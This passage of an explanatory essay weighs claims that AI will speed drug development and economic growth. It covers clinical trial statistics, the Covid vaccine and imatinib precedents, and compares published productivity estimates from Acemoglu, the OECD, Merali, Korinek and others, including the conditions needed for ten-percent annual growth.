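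Phase 1 mostly tests safety, so a high pass rate may mean only that AI is good at designing safe molecules. The rate may also be high because most AI drugs act on targets that scientists already understand. Either way, raising the phase 1 rate from 60 to 75 percent would increase approvals only from 12.5 to 15.6 per 100 candidates. Even if every candidate passed phase 1, only 21 would win approval. Doubling the number of approved drugs therefore requires better results in phase 2, where AI has not yet shown an advantage.

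Whether an AI-designed drug has passed phase 3 depends on what counts as "AI-designed". Takeda announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The biotech company Nimbus had found the molecule with software that combines physical simulation and machine learning. But scientists already knew about the protein it targets, and another drug that acts on that protein had won US approval in 2022. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

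### Do very effective drugs pass quickly?

Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect would pass much faster. The statistics support him. For a standard trial with two equal groups, the number of patients needed is roughly:

patients per group = 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. A trial of a drug with a small effect (*d* = 0.2) needs 400 patients per group, and a trial of one with a large effect (*d* = 0.8) needs only 25. If doctors can recruit 40 patients a month, recruitment takes 20 months for the first trial and just over one for the second. A larger effect doesn't shorten treatment, though, so if each patient has to take the drug for a year, the trials last 32 and 13 months.

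Amodei's example was the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, phase 3 trials began in July, and Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine in early December. In that vaccine's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group fell ill with Covid-19, an efficacy of 95 percent.

The effect was certainly large, but several other conditions made the speed possible:

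- Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years, so they already knew which viral protein to target and how to stabilise it.
- The virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months. At a tenth of the infection rate, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long or ten times as many people.
- Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could overlap stages without risking as much of their own money.
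- Regulators granted emergency authorisation after about two months of follow-up. Full US approval of the Pfizer vaccine came in August 2021.
- A vaccine against an acute infection starts to protect people within weeks.

Few of these conditions apply to Alzheimer's disease or depression. Governments could pay for factories in advance, but trials for a slow disease would still have to run long enough to show whether a treatment works.

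The leukaemia drug imatinib is a better precedent because it involved no emergency. Its first trial in people began in June 1998, and almost every patient on an adequate dose soon had normal blood counts. US regulators approved it in May 2001, less than three years later, after reviewing it for under three months. Amodei is therefore right that very effective drugs can get through trials and review quickly in ordinary times.

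The research behind imatinib also began decades before its trials. Scientists linked this leukaemia to an abnormal chromosome in 1960, and chemists made the drug in the early 1990s. Most patients now live for many years, but most keep taking medication. The drug has turned a deadly cancer into a chronic condition, as Kirchuk hopes AI will do for other cancers. It worked so well because a single faulty protein drives the disease, which isn't true of most cancers.

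### What even a very good drug has to wait for

Treatments for slow diseases such as Alzheimer's are the hardest to test within a decade. If a drug works by stopping damage ten years before memory loss begins, a trial in people at that stage would need about ten years to show that the drug prevents memory loss, however effective it is.

Safety also needs large numbers of patients, even when the benefit is obvious. If a serious side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial misses it completely is:

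chance of missing it = 0.999ⁿ

A trial that gives a drug to 160 patients has an 85 percent chance of missing a side effect that affects one in 1,000 people. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 patients. Doctors recognised the rare heart inflammation caused by mRNA vaccines only after millions of people had received them. Patients with a fatal cancer may accept the risk of an undetected side effect, but healthy people taking a drug to prevent heart disease, possibly for decades, probably won't.

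Trials are also limited by the number of volunteers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that recruitment problems already delay trials or end them early. Personalised medicine could make this worse. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease and 5 percent are willing and able to join a trial. That gives 500 volunteers for one drug, but only 25 per drug if AI divides the disease into 20 types that need different drugs. Twenty-five patients may be enough to show a benefit if a drug has a very large effect, but not to detect uncommon side effects.

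Manufacturing also takes time. A factory can produce pills by the million, but some of the most effective cancer treatments use each patient's own immune cells, which technicians have to collect, modify and return. Rod Wong, a doctor whose reply to Amodei appears in Marcus's post, lists manufacturing among the steps developers can't skip, along with mouse experiments, meetings with regulators and clinical trials. Wong says he is optimistic about AI and expects timelines to become much shorter.

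### How trials could become faster

A surrogate measure can shorten trials by giving an early sign of benefit. In HIV, the amount of virus in the blood predicts illness and death so well that regulators approve drugs on that basis. They first approved the leukemia drug imatinib based on blood and chromosome tests. A reliable early marker for Alzheimer's would help more than almost any speedup in drug design.

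However, relying on a misleading marker can kill patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. When a large trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients taking the drugs died more than twice as often. AI may find new markers in medical records, but Tomašev and colleagues note that records of past patients show correlations but don't establish causes. Researchers still have to show in a trial that changing the marker changes the outcome.

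Researchers can also test several drugs in one platform trial, like the one in ALS, using the same clinics and placebo group. Testing four drugs in separate trials, each with 80 patients on the drug and 80 on placebo, requires 640 patients. Sharing one placebo group of 80 reduces that to 400. Adding a drug to the ALS platform costs about $21 million, compared with $110 million for average phase 2 and phase 3 programmes in figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, although those programmes include far more patients.

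AI can also reduce the paperwork. Anthropic's founders write that their systems can cut the time it takes to write a trial report "from months to minutes". If that saved three months after each of the three phases, it would remove nine months from IQVIA's ten years. Better recruitment and shorter gaps between trials could save more, since recruitment and gaps cause much of the delay.

Better predictions of how drugs will affect people would address the largest source of waste in drug development. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed six decades of trials and found that 80 to 91 percent of the drugs entering them had failed. Of those failures, 77 percent were for biological reasons, such as poor safety or lack of effect. They argue for replacing animal tests with methods based on human biology, such as miniature organs grown from human cells and computer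 models. Some of the researchers work for groups that campaign against animal experiments. The failure rates show that present tests miss a great deal, but they don't prove that the alternatives would predict better.

Even a model that rejected only half of the drugs that would fail phase 2, and none of those that would pass, would raise the phase 2 success rate from 36 to 53 percent. Developers could start training such a model on companies' records of past failures, if the companies agreed to share them. There are few past trials for new kinds of targets, so developers would have to wait for results from patients, which would arrive between 2031 and 2033 for drugs designed in 2027.

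## How do economists turn AI's abilities into a GDP figure?

New medicines take about ten years to reach patients, but AI can raise output sooner by making ordinary work, such as answering customers or reviewing contracts, cheaper. Most ten-year estimates of this effect use a formula from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI affects × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

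In Acemoglu's version, AI affects tasks that account for about 20 percent of GDP. Using AI is worthwhile for 23 percent of these, which make up 4.6 percent of GDP. It saves 27 percent of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour is 53.5 percent of their total cost, so AI cuts the total cost by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The saving becomes extra output because the people and money it frees can produce something else.

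### Why the formula holds only for small changes

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy, a small percentage fall in the cost of a task raises total productivity by that percentage times the task's share of spending. If a task takes 10 percent of spending and becomes 1 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1 percent.

The theorem uses today's spending shares. But a task's share usually shrinks when the task becomes much cheaper, as agriculture's did, so further savings matter less. The table shows this for a task that takes 10 percent of spending, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use.

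| Fall in the task's cost | Output gain with fixed spending shares | Exact output gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 26% | 15% |
| 99% | 58% | 21% |

Once its cost has fallen by 90 percent, the task accounts for only 3.4 percent of spending. Even if the task became free, output would rise by 23 percent, because the other work would still need to be done.

The error is small in most published estimates because they assume moderate savings. For Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, the formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent by 2030, while the exact solution is 2.9 percent.

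### Why two estimates differ tenfold

In *AI and Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence. They got a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, whereas Acemoglu's 0.7 percent is the total for ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. The last column below shows Acemoglu's estimate with only that row's input changed to Aghion and Bunel's.

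| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | |

The share of tasks affected accounts for almost half of the gap when the ratios are compared on a logarithmic scale, and the share worth automating accounts for another third. The two sides are much closer on how much AI saves when people use it.

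The inputs also depend on one another. A broader definition of "affected" includes tasks where AI helps only a little, so the average saving should usually fall as the share of tasks rises. Aghion and Bunel use higher figures than Acemoglu for both the share and the saving. This is possible, but it requires evidence that AI saves 40 percent across the wider set of tasks.

Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points is also the middle of a wide range. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, written with Xavier Jaravel, they put the range at 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, so Acemoglu's estimate matches its lower end. They also made an estimate based on the effects of earlier technological revolutions, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 points. That method doesn't use the four inputs, but it assumes AI will affect the economy much as those technologies did.

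### A 20 percent gain, and a problem with units

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives a much higher estimate. Merali, an economist at Yale, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of 13 language models. Base pay was a fixed amount per acceptable task, so base pay per minute measures speed. It was 81 percent higher for those with AI. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8 percent.

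Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade:

productivity boost = 1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 175 percent

Merali then multiplied the share of tasks AI affects (19.9 percent), the boost (175 percent) and labour's share (57 percent) to get a gain of 19.9 percent over ten years, 30 times Acemoglu's estimate. The larger boost accounts for a factor of 6.5. Merali also leaves out the share of tasks worth automating, because he says running AI costs almost nothing compared with professional wages, and this accounts for another factor of 4.3.

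The boost shouldn't enter the formula unchanged, because Hulten's theorem is about falling costs and no cost can fall by 175 percent. If a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, the labour cost of each task falls by 64 percent. The same improvement is 101 percent in logarithms, the form in which Korinek and colleagues use the formula. For small changes the three measures are almost equal, since a 10 percent boost is a 9.1 percent saving and 9.5 percent in logarithms. For a boost this large, they give very different results:

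| How the improvement is measured | Size | TFP gain from the formula | Elasticity at which this is about right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity boost | 175% | 19.9% | 2 |
| Logarithm | 101% | 11.5% | 1 |
| Cost saving | 64% | 7.2% | 0 |

The last column depends on how spending responds to lower costs. Merali's 19.9 percent would be right if the elasticity were 2, at which people would shift so much spending to the cheaper tasks that those tasks' share of the total would grow. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exact gain is 9.7 percent, about half that.

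Two of Merali's other choices partly offset each other. The first is to use AI's abilities at the midpoint of the decade, although output at the end of the decade depends on how good AI is then. Using the tenth year instead would raise the logarithmic estimate from 11.5 to 16 percent, if the 8 percent trend lasts that long. The second is to assume that workers use AI every time they do an affected task. If they used it half the time, the 11.5 percent estimate would fall to 5.7 percent.

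The experiment may understate or overstate the boost. Participants used simple chatbots with few tools, and on tasks that required several steps in other software, AI's effect on earnings was too small to distinguish from chance. The tasks were short and came with clear instructions. Participants may also have missed some of the benefit AI could provide. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7 for quality, but people using AI averaged about 4.35 however good their model was.

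### The main estimates in common units

Some of the published estimates are for TFP, some for labour productivity and one for GDP. The table converts them all to labour productivity. If capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker, and capital earns 40 percent of income, then:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + 0.4 × labour productivity growth = TFP growth / 0.6

Economists at the OECD have published several estimates. *Miracle or Myth* (2024) gives main estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity, which is close to this ratio. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* extends the method to other rich countries. The most recent paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), calculates the gains for 65 US industries separately before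 combining them.

| Estimate | Published figure | Labour productivity, points a year | Output per worker after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years | 0.1 | +1% |
| Penn Wharton | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 | +1.5% |
| OECD 2025, countries such as Italy and Japan | Labour productivity, 0.2–0.8 points a year | 0.2–0.8 | +2–8% |
| OECD 2024, main estimates | Labour productivity, 0.4–0.9 points a year | 0.4–0.9 | +4–9% |
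| OECD 2025, countries such as the US and UK | Labour productivity, 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.4–1.3 | +4–14% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP, 0.68 points a year | 1.1 | +12% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP, up to 0.9 points a year | Up to 1.5 | Up to +16% |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity, 1.5 points a year | 1.5 | +16% |
| Merali, using logarithms | TFP 11.5% higher after ten years | 1.9 | +21% |

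The Penn Wharton row assumes that AI doesn't change the number of people in work. The conversion also raises Acemoglu's figure from 0.07 points of TFP to 0.11, which makes it look less extreme next to estimates of labour productivity.

The OECD's ranges reflect slow, medium and fast adoption. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a summary of the 2025 work, explains that countries differ because the US and UK do more of the work that AI affects most, such as finance and information technology, and their firms use AI more widely.

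### How old is the AI in these estimates?

Three of Acemoglu's four inputs depend on what AI can do, and all come from studies of early systems. The share of tasks affected comes from a 2023 study led by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI. The share worth automating comes from a study of computer vision, which Acemoglu applied to AI in general. The saving is the average of the results of two experiments. In one, people using ChatGPT took 40 percent less time to write professional documents. In the other, call centre staff using an earlier model resolved 14 percent more problems per hour.

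Acemoglu argued that these results might be too high for the wider economy, because the tasks were easy to learn and had clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks reduced his estimate to about 0.5 percent. Goldman Sachs published its forecast in March 2023, and Aghion and Bunel published theirs in June 2024, so both forecasts also predate AI agents that can work alone for hours.

More capable AI raises the formula's estimate only if it can do more tasks, is worth using for more of them, or saves more on each. Progress on very hard mathematics problems may therefore leave all three inputs unchanged, while a fall in careless mistakes could raise them all.

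Korinek and colleagues estimated the inputs for mid-2026. They used data on work people do with Claude to put the share of tasks affected at 14 percent, and a US government survey of firms to estimate that people used AI about 10 percent of the time they did such a task. They put the gain at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, which is a saving of 26 to 36 percent, and labour's share at 60 percent:

TFP gain by mid-2026 = 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) = 0.25 to 0.38 percent

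AI would then already have delivered between two fifths and three fifths of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. These inputs imply that people used AI for only 1.4 percent of all work, whereas another measure put its share at 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. At 5.7 percent, even the smaller saving gives a gain of 1 percent, more than Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. However, AI may save less on tasks where people use it only lightly.

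The next table shows Acemoglu's ten-year estimate recalculated with inputs better suited to late 2026. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how much people will use AI in 2036.

| Input | Acemoglu | Illustration | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 40% | Korinek and colleagues take 20 to 50% as the range of tasks AI could feasibly affect |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | Aghion and Bunel's figure, about five times the mid-2026 level |
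| Gain per task | 27% saving | 0.45 in logarithms (36% saving) | Top of the mid-2026 range, but below the 0.59 in Merali's experiment |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 53.5% | Unchanged |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 4.8% | |

The new total is about seven times Acemoglu's and adds roughly 0.8 points a year to labour productivity growth. If people used AI for only 23 percent of the affected tasks, the gain would fall to 2.2 percent, so adoption matters as much as ability in this estimate.

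A larger saving per task would matter even more. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's estimate with the 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year that Anthropic calculated from people's use of Claude. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic's figures are for labour productivity, not TFP. Most of the rest comes from Anthropic's larger saving per task. Conversations with Claude suggest a log gain of 1.6, meaning that tasks take about a fifth of the usual time. With a gain of 1.6 per task, TFP in the illustration rises by 17 percent according to the formula, or 13 percent according to the exact calculation with an elasticity of 0.5.

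Korinek and colleagues use a gain only about a quarter as large, based on evidence from field trials and leading firms. Their figure is a safer basis for an economy-wide estimate than Claude's own estimates of the time it saves.

The same calculation shows roughly what very fast growth would require. Suppose that within ten years AI were used in all cognitive work, which Korinek and colleagues put at 62 percent of employment, and cut the cost of that work by four fifths. TFP would rise by about 59 percent in total, or 4.7 percent a year. If capital expanded in proportion, AI would add about 8 points a year to growth. Growth near 10 percent is possible within this framework, but only if AI does far more of the economy's work than any published estimate assumes.

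### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu says his result holds if AI's effects come from savings on individual tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that a paper about AI's effect on the whole economy shouldn't leave out the most important ways AI could affect it. Most of the omissions make the estimates too low, although some make them too high.

AI raises GDP by more than it raises TFP, mainly because it also leads firms to build more capital, such as data centres. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, capital is 14 percent higher, and GDP is 8.3 percent higher. The GDP gain would shrink to 6.4 percent if capital were scarce and grow to 10 percent if firms could get as much as they wanted at today's cost.

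The formula also misses gains from new products, because it weights each task by what people spend on it now, and a service that nobody can buy yet has a weight of zero. Personal tutoring for every child, for example, would count only in proportion to what families already spend on tutors. Some new products, such as Acemoglu's example of online manipulation, would add to GDP without making people better off. Korinek and colleagues also leave out AI's use for unpaid work at home, most of which GDP doesn't count.

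Of the effects these estimates leave out, economists disagree most about the size of faster research. Aghion and colleagues call their middle estimate a lower bound because it ignores AI's ability to help produce ideas. Korinek and colleagues include research but find that it adds little by 2030. In their model, AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so if AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, research spending is also 5 percent larger, and TFP growth from new ideas rises from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. They say this estimate is probably too low because the model omits some of the ways AI and research could speed each other up. Models of very fast growth depend on that feedback.

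Adoption costs reduce the gain, at least at first, because firms have to reorganise their data, retrain staff and check AI's work before they save anything. Peter McCrory of Anthropic said at Harvard in September 2026 that large companies would see little effect until they invested in giving AI the information it needs, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (Zhao, 2026). If checking and preparation used up half of the 27 percent saving in Acemoglu's estimate, the ten-year gain would fall to 0.33 percent.

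The formula also assumes that workers displaced by AI find other productive work quickly. Korinek and colleagues drop this assumption in their full model, where displaced workers can spend months looking for a job. In their extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 37 percent higher than without AI if wages adjust at once, but only 29 percent higher if wages adjust very slowly and more people lose their jobs.

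## What would it take for growth to reach 10 percent a year?

Most estimates based on savings in today's tasks suggest that AI would add less than two percentage points a year to growth. For growth to reach 10 percent, AI would have to replace workers across much of the economy, not just help them. Many economists accept that this could happen in theory, but they disagree about how much work AI would have to take over and how much the remaining work would limit output.

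A single year of 10 percent growth is much easier to reach than a decade of it, which would make output 2.6 times as large.

### Machines that can do people's work

The supply of workers limits growth today. Firms can add machines much faster than the population grows, but a second excavator is of little use without a second driver. If capital earns 40 percent of income, adding 10 percent more machines without adding workers raises output by only about 4 percent (1.1^0.4 = 1.039).

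If machines can do all the work people do in production, 10 percent more machines produce 10 percent more output. Some of that output can be more machines, so the economy can keep growing without more workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several strands of research and concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if AI did not also automate research.

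The speed of this expansion depends on investment:

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

Full automation makes fast growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the US capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. With those figures, investing 24.5 percent of output gives growth of 2 percent a year (0.245 / 3.5 − 0.05). Growth of 10 percent requires either investing 52.5 percent of output or having machines that produce a little over twice as much per dollar.

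AI workers might be productive enough to meet this condition. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* considers a case in which computing costs no more than today and an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain. In that case, people would spend a growing share of their income on AI workers, and the effective workforce would grow by more than 10 percent a year. However, the amount of computation an AI worker needs is very uncertain. Chips also become outdated faster than buildings. If a fifth of all capital had to be replaced each year, 10 percent growth would take twice as much investment.

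A larger AI workforce could also produce more ideas, so doubling the number of machines could more than double output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give this as one of three reasons AI could make growth about ten times as fast. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that these don't decisively rule out such growth, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely.

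*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year, but wages fall by about 85 percent. Both happen because labour is no longer scarce once machines can do every job. A worker then can't earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

### How the remaining tasks hold output back

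While people still do some of the work, their tasks can become bottlenecks. The elasticity of substitution measures how serious this is. At an elasticity of 0.5, and with all tasks equally important, the relationship is:

1 / output = average of (1 / quantity produced) across all tasks

Suppose each task starts with a quantity of 1, so output is also 1. AI then makes half of all tasks free and available in unlimited quantities. For those tasks, 1 divided by the quantity is zero.

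If no workers change tasks, the other half of the tasks still have a quantity of 1. The average reciprocal is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, so output doubles. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, those tasks have twice as many workers and a quantity of 2. The average reciprocal is then ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼, so output quadruples.

A doubling over ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year (2^(1/10) = 1.072), and a quadrupling means about 15 percent (4^(1/10) = 1.149). Adding ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would raise these rates to about 9 and 17 percent.

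The same calculation works for other shares of tasks:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Growth per year over ten years | Output if workers move | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 3.6% | 2.0 | 7.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2% | 4 | 14.9% |
| 62% | 2.6 | 10.2% | 6.9 | 21% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 100 | 58% |

Cognitive jobs make up 62 percent of US employment. In this example, making all of that work free would give 10 percent annual growth for a decade, even if nobody changed jobs and robots didn't improve.

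But the result depends heavily on AI doing the work for free. If half of all tasks become ten times cheaper and workers move to where they are most useful, output rises 2.3-fold over ten years, or 8.7 percent a year. If AI instead makes people 57 percent more productive at half of all tasks, output rises by only 24 percent, or about 2 percent a year. AI that helps people with almost everything can therefore add less to growth than AI that completely takes over a third of their work.

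The elasticity matters just as much, and economists don't know it well. The estimates that Korinek and colleagues cite range from below one to above one. These are the results when half of all tasks become free:

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth if workers stay put | Growth if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3% a year | 9.7% a year |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 41% |
| 1 or more | Unlimited | Unlimited |

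The example leaves out capital. Its gains also happen only once, so growth returns to its old rate after ten years unless AI takes over more tasks.

### Why weak links could slow growth for decades

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti measure how much automation has contributed to US growth and project its future effects. They use the idea of "weak links", which are tasks that hold back the rest. If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of that one task.

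They find that firms gain little at the moment they automate a task, because they switch when a machine costs about the same as a worker. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. After 20 years at that rate, a machine's productivity relative to a worker's is 1.8 times what it was at the start. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

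In their projection, automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least 50 years. But if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their own measurement of automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. Their paper is also preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises an earlier version of it, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable only after 2100.

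The 2.5 percent figure also assumes that automation continues much as it has since 1950, which AI companies dispute. But Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he thinks AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

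### A model in which growth explodes easily

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model produces very fast growth even though it includes bottlenecks. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in world output can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

To make the model more realistic, they then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Even with all three, growth reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. That matches the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century.

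The economy in GATE grows quickly partly because its bottlenecks are weaker than in the worked example, with a standard setting that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. Even at that elasticity, making 30 percent of tasks free multiplies output by at most 2.5, which equals five years of growth at 20 percent. Fast growth can therefore last only while AI keeps taking over more tasks. GATE also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, so it leaves out most of the delay before AI is actually used for that task.

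Potlogea and Ho themselves doubt some of the results. The standard version predicted growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The largest commitment they mention, OpenAI's Stargate project, was $500 billion. Adding the first two obstacles only reduced the ideal investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent.

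The investment figure is a serious problem because investment is one of the causes of the fast growth. If investors know something that the model leaves out, such as the cost of automating physical work, the growth forecast is also too high. Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main reason for the gap. They note that leaving out robotics and slow adoption makes GATE's forecasts too high, while leaving out TFP growth makes them too low. They conclude that explosive growth is neither certain nor impossible.

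### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model a shorter period and separate what AI can do from how much people use it. These are the main inputs and results of their three scenarios:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
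| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in early 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
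| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth passes 10 percent only in the extreme scenario, where AI's share of all work rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent in early 2030, or about eight percentage points a year. The share of work tasks done with AI's help, a broader measure, has been rising by about two points a year. At that pace, it would reach 30 percent in about 2038.

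The 15.4 percent figure is for the year when AI use is spreading fastest. Growth couldn't stay that high for long in this model, because AI can never affect more than the 62 percent of tasks that make up cognitive work.

In the extreme scenario, extra capital contributes more to growth than higher productivity does. Extra capital adds roughly 21 log points to GDP and total factor productivity adds about 13, while higher unemployment subtracts about 5. The result depends on how easily firms can finance and build data centres. If capital were scarce, GDP would be 21 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower. If firms could get all the capital they wanted at today's cost, GDP would be 43 percent higher.

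Korinek and colleagues leave out robotics, which makes the extreme scenario too low, especially after 2030. They also leave out weak demand, which probably makes it too high. If almost 12 percent of workers lost their jobs and cut their spending, firms would sell less and might dismiss more people.

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and that firms adopt quickly. Some economists who reviewed the work considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show.

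Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use, then put each person's answers into the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The public's answers imply much faster growth than most economists expect, although the survey didn't ask about growth itself.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

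Benjamin Moll, who has bet against a year of 15 percent growth, and his fellow economist Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep exploding. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas show that a textbook model can easily produce double-digit growth, but argue that this requires five assumptions to hold together:

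1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 17 percent. But they aren't independent, which probably makes the combined chance higher. AI that can automate research, for instance, would probably also be able to automate much other work.

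Fast automation is the hardest assumption to defend, because firms took decades to reorganise around earlier technologies. The best reply is that AI doesn't have to take over the whole economy. In the worked example, a decade of 10 percent growth requires AI to make 61 percent of tasks free if workers stay in their current work, but only 38 percent if they all move to other work. AI is also software, which firms can install much faster than they could rewire a factory. Even so, reaching 38 percent of tasks in ten years would require AI to spread far faster than it has recently, and making a task free is a much higher standard than using AI to help with it.

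The assumption about spending concerns things AI can't fully automate. People may pay for a human nurse, teacher or musician because the person is part of what they are buying. Other jobs are too messy to automate, and some physical inputs are scarce. As automated goods become cheaper, these things take up a growing share of spending.

Supporters of fast growth can reply that these items limit the level of output, and the limit may be far above today's level. Suppose they make up 20 percent of the economy and everything else becomes free. At an elasticity of 0.5, output could still rise fivefold without any more of the scarce items, equivalent to growth of 17 percent a year for ten years. This argument supports a decade of fast growth, but not indefinite growth. It also assumes AI can automate the other 80 percent.

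The assumption about buyers is a serious one, because workers would receive little of the new income. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income barely changes, while income from capital is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The owners of capital would have to spend or invest most of the gain. Investment is also demand, so an economy that puts half of its output into new machines needs less consumer spending for the time being. But firms will build machines only if they expect customers later.

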